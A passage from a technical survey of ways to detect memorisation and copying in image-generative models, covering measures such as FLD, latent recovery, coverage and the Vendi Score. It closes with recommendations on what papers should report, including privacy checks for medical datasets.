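They also found that GANs give higher likelihood to images with large flat areas. Van den Burg and Williams cite earlier work in which models with tractable densities gave higher likelihood to images from outside the training domain. Overfitting could therefore go unnoticed if the held-out images are plainer than the training images, which is another reason to choose the held-out set at random.

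### Memorised images behind a healthy average

An average over thousands of images can look normal while a model memorises a few of them. To find these, van den Burg and Williams compare the probability of each training image $x_i$ under a model trained with it and a model trained without it:

$$M_i = \ln P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \ln P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $P$ is an average over repeated training runs with different random starts. In the opening example, removing the training point 1 leaves the copier with one narrow curve at 0. The log density at 1 falls from 2.99 to −4,996, so the memorisation score is about 4,999. If the single wide curve moves to 0 and keeps its width, the log density at 1 falls from −0.73 to −2.23, so the score is 1.5.

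Retraining a model once for every image takes too much computation, so they split the training set into ten parts and train ten models, each with a different part left out. They repeat this with ten different splits, so each image is in the training set of 90 models and absent from that of the other ten.

They trained VAEs on handwritten digits at two learning rates. The higher rate produced a clear gap between training and test loss, and the lower rate produced none. Even at the lower rate, the largest memorisation score was about 80. The image with that score was an outlier when left out of training, with a log density of about −178. Including it raised its log density to about −97, close to the average for other images of the same digit, which is an increase in density of more than 10³⁵ times.

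The gap between average training and held-out likelihood is roughly the average of these scores, so it can miss such cases. If 60 of 60,000 images had a score of 80 and the rest had zero, the gap would be 0.08 nats, while typical log densities are around −100. At the higher learning rate, the largest scores were already high before the gap appeared, so stopping training when it appears would not prevent this kind of memorisation.

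Memorised images are also hard to recognise from their log density or appearance. On celebrity faces, more than half of the images with the top 5% of memorisation scores had log densities within the middle 90% of all values. On CIFAR-10, some of the most memorised images looked odd, but others looked much like images with low scores.

Van den Burg and Williams do not say what counts as a high score, and they warn that scores from different datasets may not be comparable. On CIFAR-10, scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97, or only 0.05 bits per dimension. The score is averaged over many training runs, so it describes a training method rather than one particular finished model.

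Most authors cannot train 100 copies of a large generator. An alternative that needs less compute is to train two models on different random halves of the data and use each as the held-out reference for the other's training images. The scores would be noisier, and models trained on half the data probably memorise more than the final one, but the scores would still show which images to search for among the generator's samples.

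### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, compute a held-out likelihood from samples alone, so their score (FLD) also works for GANs. It resembles a Parzen estimate, but each bell curve has its own width, and the training images determine those widths. The steps are:

1. Convert the generated, training and held-out images to features, normally with DINOv2.
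2. Place a bell curve on each generated image. The density at any point is the average of all the curves.
3. Choose the width of every curve to make the training images as likely as possible.
4. Compute the average log density of the held-out images.

A curve centred very close to a training image becomes extremely narrow in step 3, because a narrow curve gives that image a very high density. In the opening example, if a generator produced −0.01 and 1.01, the fitted widths would be about 0.01, as narrow as the copier's, and the held-out point at 0.5 would get almost no density. If the generator produced only 0.5, the best width would be 0.5, which gives the wide curve and a held-out log density of −0.23.

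With $d$ features, the score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\ln p_{\hat\sigma}(\text{held-out} \mid \text{generated}) - C$$

Here $\ln p_{\hat\sigma}$ is the average from step 4, and the constant $C$ makes a perfect generator score zero. A lower FLD is better. To estimate $C$, they treat one half of the training set as the generated images and fit the widths to the other half. The generalisation gap is FLD on the training images minus FLD on the held-out images, and they define a negative gap as overfitting.

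To test the FLD gap, they gradually replaced samples from PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, with copies of CIFAR-10 training images. They also tried blurred, cropped and otherwise altered copies. The FLD gap detected overfitting for every alteration, though less clearly for large alterations. The corresponding FID gap fluctuated and stayed small. The authenticity measure and the $C_T$ test each missed some cases.

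The results for real generators are harder to interpret. The table shows some of them, including the gap Jiralerspong and colleagues found when they used Inception features instead.

| Generator | FLD (DINOv2) | Gap (DINOv2) | Gap (Inception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFGM++, CIFAR-10 | 4.58 | −0.35 | +0.06 |
| StyleGAN-XL, CIFAR-10 | 5.58 | −0.23 | +0.13 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, CIFAR-10 | 6.86 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
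| LOGAN (an older GAN), CIFAR-10 | 18.94 | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| DiT-XL-2, ImageNet | 1.98 | −0.99 | −1.94 |
| RQ-Transformer, ImageNet | 11.55 | −0.53 | −1.18 |

They conclude that modern CIFAR-10 generators overfit in a benign way, since their held-out FLD is still good. But whether a generator appears overfit depends on the feature space. Six of the eight they compared have a negative gap with DINOv2 features, but only two do with Inception features.

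On ImageNet, all six generators have a clearly negative gap in both feature spaces. As with FID, the difference between ImageNet's validation and training photographs could produce such a gap without any copying. With Inception features, some generators have a negative FLD, which is better than a perfect generator should get. Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest this happens because Inception was trained on the same ImageNet training photographs.

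### Criticism of FLD

*PALATE* (Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing score, tests FLD on generated images mixed with increasing shares of training images. FLD stayed nearly flat for most of the range, then rose abruptly when almost every image was a copy. At 100% copies it became unstable, with values up to about 10 million.

Most of this follows from the inequality behind the 99% noise example. Copied samples get curves too narrow to reach any held-out image. If a share $r$ of the samples are copies, the held-out density therefore falls to about $1-r$ of its former value, which adds $-(100/d)\ln(1-r)$ to FLD. With 1,024 features, as in a common version of DINOv2, 90% copies would add only about 0.22 and 99% copies about 0.45, both less than the difference between PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL. Once every sample is a copy, no wide curves remain and the score becomes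 very large. Jiralerspong and colleagues accept that FLD gives more weight to fidelity and diversity than to novelty, and argue that a model that copies often is still useful if it also produces new images.

Dziarmaga and colleagues also report that FLD fluctuates with the number of samples, and that 30,000 ImageNet samples exceeded the memory of their graphics card. Jiralerspong and colleagues consider 10,000 samples enough.

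It is uncertain how well the gap tracks copying. Among 13 CIFAR-10 generators, Dziarmaga and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.63 between the gap and the share of copies, counting a more negative gap as more copying. With so few generators, that result is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. Dziarmaga and colleagues also found that the gap, unlike most other measures, changed when they replaced the training set with test images. Their own memorisation measure had a similar correlation with the share of copies, 0.65, but its scores for the 13 generators all lay between 0.5000 and 0.5018.

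The fitted curves may be most useful for finding samples to inspect for copying. Jiralerspong and colleagues rank samples by the highest density each sample's curve gives to any training image. On CIFAR-10, every model they examined had near-copies at the top of the ranking, and for PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near-copies still appeared 1% of the way down. An author can therefore compute FLD for the overall comparison and run the nearest-neighbour search on the top-ranked samples.

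### Latent recovery for GANs

A nearest-neighbour search starts from a generated image and looks for a similar training image. Latent recovery works in the opposite direction. It takes a real image $y$ and searches for the random input that makes the generator reproduce it as closely as possible:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - y\rVert^2$$

An overfitted generator should reproduce training images more accurately than held-out ones. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* divides the difference between the two sets' median errors by the held-out median, and counts a result above 10% as overfitting. It also applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full error distributions, with a threshold of $p$ < 0.01.

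| Generator trained on celebrity faces | Training images | Gap in median error | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 97% | 0 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% | 0 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 18% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| GLO | 26,000 | 4% | 0.21 |

GLO (generative latent optimisation) pairs each training image with a fixed random input and trains the generator to reproduce the image from it, so it memorises small datasets easily. None of the three ordinary GANs tested on faces showed overfitting, but they could not be trained well on small datasets, so they could not be tested where copying was most likely. CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another and trains partly on reconstruction error, showed a gap of 26% even with 4,096 images.

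Friedman and Weiss ran the same kind of search on modern GANs. For StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet, the error was about ten times as large for training images as for images the GAN had generated. When they searched for a particular bird from the training set, the search returned a realistic picture of a different bird. The generator therefore could not produce most training images, though this doesn't rule out copies of a few.

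Recovery error also depends heavily on the kind of image. A GAN trained only on blue herons reproduced sports cars about as well as herons, and plain single-colour images better than either. A low error therefore does not show that an image was in the training set, and errors on training images need to be compared with errors on held-out images from the same source.

The search can also fail. For one GAN, it found a plausible match for only 68% of training images, though restarting it from ten random inputs raised this to 98%. For another GAN, trained on bedroom photographs, the search could not reproduce even the model's own outputs. An author should first run the search on generated images, which have an exact match, and abandon the method if it cannot find those matches.

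Like an average likelihood, the median and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss memorisation of a small share of the training images. If a GAN has memorised 1% of them, the two distributions of errors differ by at most about one percentage point at any threshold, and the test would need more than 50,000 images in each set to detect that at $p$ < 0.01. It is better to also sort the errors and look at the training images that the generator reproduces far more accurately than any held-out image. The original study found another limit to its method with a GAN trained on photographs of towers. The Eiffel Tower was clearly recognisable in the generated pictures, so a GAN can learn a particular object without memorising any one photograph of it.

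## Measuring diversity

A model that stores only part of its training set usually produces less variety than the real data, so a measure of variety can detect it. The measure does not detect the replay model, because that model stores the whole set.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) split quality into precision, which is how much of the generated output looks real, and recall, which is how much of the real data the generator covers. Their method gives a curve, which Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues replaced with two numbers in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They convert equal numbers of real and generated images to features and draw a ball around each image, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Together, the balls in each set estimate the region that set occupies.

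- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image.
- Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

They use *k* = 3 and 50,000 images each of real and generated data. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) draw balls only around real images, because generators tend to produce outliers, and the balls around those would be very large.

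- Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated image, divided by *k*.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

Suppose the real images have feature values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and *k* = 2. The ball around 20 reaches its second-nearest neighbour, 2, so its radius is 18. A generator that produces 8, 10, 12 and 14 has a precision of 1, because all four lie inside that ball. Density is 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5, coverage is 1/5 = 0.2 and recall is 0.

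The expected coverage of a perfect generator can be calculated. A real image's ball contains no generated image only if the *k* images nearest to it, out of all the real and generated ones, are all real. With equal numbers of each kind, the chance of that is about (1/2)ᵏ, or 1/32 for *k* = 5, so coverage should be about 0.969. Naeem and colleagues recommend *k* = 5 with 10,000 images of each kind for this reason. A perfect generator's density should average exactly 1. Precision and recall have no such formula, and for two identical 64-dimensional Gaussian distributions they were only 0.68 and 0.67.

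### Three generators compared

Suppose three generators learn from 10,000 images and each produces 10,000 samples. A full copier returns every training image once. A partial copier returns 1,000 of the training images, chosen at random, ten times each. A good model makes 10,000 new images from the true distribution. The table gives their scores, with *k* = 3 for precision and recall and *k* = 5 for density and coverage. The values 0.68 and 0.67 come from the bell-curve data, and the rest follow from the definitions.

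| Generator | Real images used | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | Training or held-out | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Full copier | Training | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Full copier | Held-out | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Partial copier | Training | 1 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Partial copier | Held-out | 0.68 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

The full copier beats the good model on all four measures when they are computed against training images. The two score the same against held-out images, because a set of training images is a random sample from the true distribution. If the full copier drew its samples at random, some images would repeat and its held-out coverage would fall to about 0.91. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues interpret recall as roughly the fraction of the training set that the generator can reproduce, so perfect recall is an odd goal.

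Recall and coverage do detect the partial copier. Its recall is 0 on held-out images because each sample has nine exact duplicates, so the distance to its third-nearest neighbour, and therefore the radius of its ball, is zero. Its coverage is 0.38 because there are only 1,000 distinct samples to 10,000 real images, and 1 − (10/11)⁵ = 0.38. Precision and density do not change with the number of distinct images, so they do not detect the duplication.

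Coverage can detect a generator that copies its training images only if the generator stores fewer images than the evaluator samples, or not many more. A generator that stored a tenth of ImageNet would hold 120,000 photographs, and 10,000 random draws would include about 9,600 different ones. Its expected coverage would be 0.965, against 0.969 for a perfect generator.

To run the check:

1. Take 10,000 held-out images and 10,000 generated ones, with the same mix of classes.
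2. Convert them to features with a network chosen in advance, and report the network, *k* and both set sizes.
3. Compute coverage and recall, then compute both again with a second set of real images in place of the generated ones.
4. Repeat with training images as the real set and report the gap, as with FID.

Naeem and colleagues also tested how recall and coverage change when a generator loses variety. Their real data had ten clusters, and they gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Coverage fell steadily, while recall did not fall until that cluster held 90% of the samples. They saw the same with handwritten digits. When they added unrealistic outliers to GAN samples, recall rose by 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. Coverage is therefore the better of the two to report.

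### Counting repeats

A simpler check uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Similarly, a generator limited to *N* equally likely images tends to repeat an image within a sample much smaller than *N*. A sample of 250 contains 250 × 249/2 = 31,125 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*. For *N* = 50,000, the expected number of matches is 0.62, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.62), or about 46%.

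Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate how many distinct images a model can produce from how often its samples contain duplicates. They draw a sample, use a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs by eye for duplicates. They repeat this to find the sample size *s* at which half the samples contain a duplicate, and estimate the number of distinct images as about *s*². If all images are equally likely, a more exact estimate is 0.72*s*². Counting repeats in a larger sample is more precise. For example, 1,000 samples form 499,500 pairs, so if ten pairs match, the estimate is 499,500/10, or about 50,000 images, give or take a third.

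Unlike coverage, this check can raise suspicion that a generator only copies its training set. If it estimates that a CIFAR-10 generator can produce about 50,000 distinct images, the size of the training set, the generator may be copying that set. Running the same search on real held-out images shows how many near-duplicates to expect without copying. Occasional copying is much harder to detect. If 10% of samples are copies, only 1% of pairs consist of two copies, so the estimate rises to about five million, and it takes about 2,600 samples to have an even chance of finding a repeat.

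The estimate also depends on how evenly the generator's output is spread across distinct images. If the generator produces one picture 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a sample of 20 contains a repeat 61% of the time. The estimate would then be a few hundred distinct images, though the true number might be huge. Arora and Zhang accept this because producing one picture that often is itself a failure.

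They applied the check to well-known GANs of the time. For two versions of DCGAN, an early image GAN, samples of about 400 celebrity faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests the models could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, while the training set had over 200,000. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to random inputs, needed samples of about 1,000 to reach that rate, which suggests about a million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10 they tested another GAN class by class. Duplicates appeared within 50 samples for cars and frogs, and within 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. A duplicate within 50 samples suggests the GAN could produce at most 2,500 different cars, half the number in the training set.

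The training images nearest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so Arora and Zhang concluded that these GANs had lost variety without memorising. Enlarging the discriminator increased the estimated number of distinct images, up to a point.

The check was unreliable when samples were poor. Faces generated by a VAE were too blurry to judge whether two were the same. For a GAN trained on bedrooms, the closest pairs were corrupted pictures that shared a noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

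### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure variety without any real images. The user picks a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones, and fills an *n* by *n* matrix $K$ with the similarities between all pairs of samples. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula treats them as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. The result is an effective number of distinct images, from 1 when all samples are the same to *n* when no two have anything in common. For two images with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75.

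*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, a 2026 benchmark, groups the Vendi Score with other measures that estimate an effective number of items or modes. The number is easy to interpret, but it depends on the similarity function. With Inception features, Friedman and Dieng got 19.5 for CIFAR-10, although the set has tens of thousands of different photographs, because most photographs are fairly similar to each other in that feature space. The score is therefore useful mainly for comparing a generator with real data:

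| Dataset | Real images | Generator | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.50 | Diffusion model (IDDPM) | 16.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.50 | VAE (VDVAE) | 12.87 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 43.93 | Diffusion model (IDDPM) | 24.28 |
| Bedrooms | 8.99 | GAN (StyleGAN2) | 8.76 |
| Bedrooms | 8.99 | Diffusion model (ADM) | 7.97 |

None of the tested generators matched the diversity of its training data. On bedrooms, the diffusion model had better precision and recall than the GAN but a lower Vendi Score, so the scores capture different information. Two GANs tested on a set of 1,000 digit combinations both produced all 1,000, but their Vendi Scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the real images.

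Random noise can have a high Vendi Score, so Friedman and Dieng advise reporting a quality score with it. A bigger gap is that the Vendi Score doesn't detect copying. A model that reproduces its whole training set gets the same score as that set, which no non-copying model in Friedman and Dieng's comparison did. A model that copies only part of the set may score nearly as high. When similarity is the dot product of two feature vectors, the score can be computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of average feature products, with one row and one column per feature. Like FID, the score then depends only on averages, and a random tenth of a large training set would have almost the same averages as the whole set.

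*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores with different orders. Low orders give rare items more weight, and the infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for diversity and the infinite order for duplication and memorisation, partly because the infinite order correlates strongly with the modified $C_T$. This is weak support because Stein and colleagues found that the modified $C_T$ does not track the share of copies well. The infinite order can detect repeated outputs, but its formula includes no training images, so it cannot show whether those outputs are copies of training images.

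### Variety within a class

A generator can produce all 1,000 ImageNet classes with very little variety in each. The earlier replay model with one stored photograph per class had an IS of 882, and its Vendi Score within every class would be exactly 1. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found milder cases in BigGAN, which had very low recall but quite good FID for lemons and broccoli. Pictures of lemons vary little, so a generator can miss much of that variation and still closely match the real mean and covariance.

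Measures that need many neighbours do not work well on one class at a time. Stein and colleagues had 100 generated images per ImageNet class, too few for reliable recall or coverage, so they used the Vendi Score within classes instead. Such a comparison should use equal numbers of real and generated images, because the score cannot exceed the number of images and tends to rise with it.

### Training a classifier on generated images

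Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) test the variety of generated images in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replace each ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class, train a standard classifier on the generated set, and measure its accuracy on real validation images. This accuracy is the classification accuracy score (CAS).

| Images used to train the classifier | CAS | IS | FID |
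|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 (a VAE-based model) | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions of real photographs | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |

VQ-VAE-2 had much worse IS and FID than BigGAN-deep, but a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images was more accurate on real photographs. Reducing the variety of BigGAN-deep's images made the metrics disagree more. At the lowest-variety setting, its IS was 339, above that of the real photographs, and its CAS was 5.1%. CAS also shows which classes a generator models poorly. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

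Ravuri and Vinyals state that a model that memorises its training set gets the same CAS as real data. Their results for VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions come close to demonstrating this. VQ-VAE-2 compresses and rebuilds each photograph, so the reconstructions are slightly degraded copies, and their CAS is 15 points above that of the best generator in the table. Reports of a high CAS should therefore include a search for copies.

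Ravuri and Vinyals suggest a variant that is harder to satisfy by copying, the naive augmentation score, which trains the classifier on real and generated images together. Copies add no information to the originals, so any clear gain must come from new images. Adding BigGAN-deep's least varied samples raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the classifier's five best guesses) by about 0.2 percentage points, while samples from the other models lowered it. If accuracy doesn't improve, that does not indicate copying, since unrealistic new images also lower accuracy.

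### Criticism of the ball-based measures

Several papers since 2025 argue that precision, recall, density and coverage are unreliable even for their stated purpose. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures through 14 simple tests with known answers. One test uses two uniform cubes that share a fifth of their volume, so a good measure should give about 0.2. Another uses points on two spheres of different sizes, which do not overlap. Every measure failed many of the tests, and Räisä and colleagues state in their abstract that "all current generative fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed". They recommend checking that a measure works in a similar setting before relying on it.

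*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains why coverage can miss uneven variety. One generated sample is enough to cover a ball, so further samples there don't raise the score. Suppose a generator produces half as many images as it should in one half of the data and one and a half times as many in the other. With *k* = 5, coverage is 0.87 in the neglected half and 0.99 in the other. The average is 0.93, compared with 0.97 for an even split, despite a threefold imbalance. *CADMA* similarly objects that two generators can have similar recall when one omits whole modes and the other collapses within them. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues for returning to full precision-recall curves, because a single pair of numbers omits most of the difference between two distributions.

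Vashist and colleagues published a counterexample in November 2026. The real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the origin. The generated data are the origin and the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and about 12% larger. With *k* = 1, the ball around each real point has radius 1.18, the distance to the next corner. The origin is 1 away from every real corner, and each generated corner is 0.66 from its two nearest real ones, so every generated point lies inside at least one of these balls. Every real corner also lies inside the ball around the origin, which has radius 1.12, the distance to the generated corners. Precision, recall and coverage are therefore all 1, and density is 2.5. The means and covariances also match, so the Fréchet distance is zero.

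Eleven points are a very small sample, and in two dimensions the balls would shrink as the sample grew. But in spaces with hundreds of features, neighbours stay far apart even in large samples, so the problem could persist. Vashist and colleagues tested this with 5,000 photographs from LAION. They encoded each one with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the code and decoded it, which visibly damaged the picture. At the strongest noise, precision and recall were still 1.00, coverage was 0.99 and density had fallen only from 1.21 to 1.18.

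This test is more relevant to copying than to ordinary generation, because each damaged picture had its own original in the reference set and only had to stay within that original's ball. A new image has no such original. The result does mean that a model that copies could add noise to its stored photographs with hardly any effect on its scores.

Recall also tracked changes in the variety of real photographs poorly. When Vashist and colleagues reduced 50,000 distinct ImageNet images to 20,000 and replaced the rest with exact copies, recall fell from 0.71 to 0.49. At 10,000 distinct images, each repeated five times, it dropped to exactly 0, for the same reason as for the partial copier. But when they gave 100 of the 1,000 classes 90% of the images, recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74. Scores also depend on the choice of *k*. For one generator, coverage was 0.50 at *k* = 1, 0.97 at *k*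 = 5 and 1.00 at *k* = 20.

### Chamfer distance and copying

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with plain distances. For a set $A$ and a set $B$, the one-sided Chamfer distance is

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert f(a)-f(b_j^*)\rVert$$

where $f$ gives an image's features and $b_1^*,\dots,b_K^*$ are the $K$ images in $B$ nearest to $a$. Chamfer-Fidelity goes from generated images to real ones, and Chamfer-Coverage goes from real images to generated ones. Lower is better for both. For the two pentagons with $K$ = 1, they are 0.72 and 0.66, so the measure detects the difference. For the damaged photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0 as the noise increased. An author can also trace the score to individual images, such as the real photographs that no sample comes near.

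Copying also scores well under this definition. With $K$ = 1 and the training set as the real images, every sample from a replay model is at distance zero from its original, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 0, the best possible value. Chamfer-Coverage also reaches 0 once the model has returned every training image. In the earlier example with training values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, a replay model that returned each value once would score 0 on both. A generator that made the plausible new values 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 18 would score a worse 0.8 on both.

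Chamfer-Fidelity is almost the same quantity as the distance $s$ in MiFID, but MiFID penalises a low value, whereas a low value is good under Chamfer-Fidelity.

In their ImageNet benchmark, Vashist and colleagues compare 100,000 samples with 100,000 images drawn at random from about 1.2 million training photographs. This limits how much copying can improve the score, since only about 8% of a replay model's samples would have their original among the reference images. The other copies would score like new real photographs, so the replay model would score about 8% better than a perfect generator on both measures. Chamfer distance also needs a reference value. On Inception features, a one-step generator scored 10.50 on Chamfer-Fidelity, slightly better than real training images at 10.59.

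A model that only copied its training images would score like any other set of real photographs when compared with held-out images. As with FID, copying shows up as a clearly smaller distance to training images than to an equal number of held-out images.

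## What to report beside a headline score, and how to read it

Each check misses some kind of bad generator, so a paper should report several on the same batch of images. The batch should come from the checkpoint and settings that produced the headline score, including the guidance or truncation level and the number of denoising steps. A search that finds no copies at one guidance level is weak evidence that the model doesn't copy at another.

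### A minimal set for any paper

The work starts before training. The authors withhold 10,000 images at random, or about a tenth of a smaller dataset, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. After training they run the checks in this order:

| Check | Sample sizes | Details to print with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score of real images | 10,000 held-out images, and several random sets of 10,000 training images | Scoring code, network, resizing, class mix, average and spread |
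| FID against training and held-out images | The same 10,000 generated images against 10,000 of each | Both scores and how much the training score varies between random sets |
| Nearest-neighbour search | At least 10,000 samples against the whole training set | Distance, cut-off, share of 1,000 altered training images that the search found, number of copies, 20 closest pairs |
| Held-out likelihood or loss, if the model has one | All held-out images and as many training images | Both averages, and whether they are exact values or bounds |
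| Coverage | 10,000 generated and 10,000 held-out images | Network, *k*, and the coverage of a second set of real images |

None of this requires training another model. An author who wants a tighter limit on copying can search more samples.

### A fuller set for small, private or medical datasets

Copying is a bigger risk when the training set is small. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites work in which diffusion models leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images and 33% of a larger set of knee MRI scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites a later evaluation across several kinds of scan, which identified over 37% of patient records as memorised and nearly 70% of generated samples as copies of patients' images. Weaker generators copied too, but their poor image quality made the copies harder to recognise.

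For such data, authors should split the images by patient, because scans of one person on both sides of the split would hide copying. They should also check every image they plan to release against the training set. *LCMem* (2025) describes a detector that checks whether a generated image shows a training patient. It takes 1.3 milliseconds to compare a sample with up to 122,825 training images, so checking 20,000 images would take under half a minute. On the best of five datasets its AUC was 0.996, meaning it ranked a known patient above a new one 99.6% of the time.

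The detector needs testing on known copies from the same kind of data. *Ensuring data protection for eye images* did this by rotating, flipping and cropping photographs of 704 students' eyes, on the expectation that a working detector would flag most of the altered versions.

Majhi and Bagchi's relabelling test belongs in the fuller set of checks because people find it hard to judge by eye whether two similar scans show the same patient. A suitable size is 5,000 generated samples, at least 1,000 training images and an equal number of held-out images, provided that the training images in the test are a large enough share of the whole training set.

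A membership inference attack tries to guess, from the model or its output, whether a particular image was in the training set. With 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out images, random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, give or take 0.013, so 0.53 would already be a warning. Because the AUC is an average, authors should also report how many patients the attack identifies with near certainty.

Rare cases need their own check. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, inserted a small artificial feature into a few training images and looked for it in the generated ones. The models either never produced the feature or reproduced the whole image that contained it. Unusual labels and prompts made copying more likely, so authors should also generate images from the rarest label combinations in their data. Dombrowski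 and Kainz also say that, for large datasets, finding no copies among the samples is not sufficient evidence that there are none.

*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, which discusses the planned European Health Data Space, proposes similar evidence for deciding whether a synthetic dataset is anonymous under European data protection law. Attacks should do no better than guessing, no small group of patients should be recognisable, and searches should find no sign of copying. The article recommends treating the data as personal if any of these conditions is not met, and notes that the European Union has no rules specifically for synthetic data.

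### Expected readings

The next table shows the expected result of each check for six kinds of generator. "Reference" means the score of real held-out images, and a dash means the result is much the same as for a good model. The copying test is the relabelled count of near-duplicates.

| Generator | IS or FID | Held-out FID minus training FID | Nearest training images | Copying test | Likelihood | Coverage of held-out images |
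|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | Close to the reference | About 0 | No closer than for held-out images | High p-value | Equal on both sets | About 0.97 |
| Full copier | Better than the reference | Positive, but tiny for a large training set | Almost every sample matches | Very low p-value | Far better on training images | — |
| Copier of a small subset | Often worse than the reference | — | Almost every sample matches, with the same images recurring | Low p-value if the test includes at least five copied images | Poor on both sets | Low |
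| Model with rare copies | — | — | A few matches at the top of a large ranking | Low p-value if the test includes at least five copied images | — | — |
| Underfitted model | Worse than the reference | — | — | — | Poor on both sets | Usually low |
| Model tuned to the score | Better than the reference | Positive, like a full copier's | — | — | — | — |

Neither the score alone nor the FID gap can distinguish a model that only copies its training set from one tuned to the score. Training a generator on FID pulls the feature mean and covariance of its samples towards those of the training set, including their chance deviations from the true distribution. Replaying the training set has the same effect. The nearest-neighbour search distinguishes the two models, and a Fréchet distance computed with a network not used in the tuning also helps.

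Only the nearest-neighbour search and the copying test can detect all three kinds of copier, and both need enough images to do so. The likelihood column assumes that the model with rare copies has stored only a few training images. If it has stored the whole set but seldom reproduces it, the training likelihood will be clearly better than the held-out likelihood.

The FID gaps in the table apply when the held-out images are a random split. On ImageNet, the good model's gap would be about 0.8.

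### What current papers report

Image-generation papers mostly report quality scores. Dombrowski and Kainz say that diffusion models are evaluated mainly on FID, with precision and recall used for diversity. Yang and colleagues compare released ImageNet generators on FID, IS, precision, recall and their own average ratio, FDr⁶, but do not measure copying. A model that simply reproduced its training images should do at least as well as real validation photographs on all five metrics.

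The comparison includes a row for real images, which more papers should do. The validation photographs have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. Every generator has a higher precision, from 0.76 to 0.82, more likely because generators favour typical pictures than because their pictures are more realistic than photographs. Without the row for real images, a reader would probably take 0.82 as the best result.

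Some recent papers check for copying. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* compared how similar its samples and validation images were to the training set. In *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching*, She, Su and Wang (2026) measured the distances from their samples to the training and validation sets on a small version of ImageNet.

Checks for memorisation are usually voluntary. The Kaggle dog competition run by Bai and colleagues is a rare benchmark that penalised copying in its ranking. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist, which She and colleagues attach to their paper. Its first two questions cover whether the claims are accurate and whether the paper discusses limitations, and an author could answer both without looking for copies.

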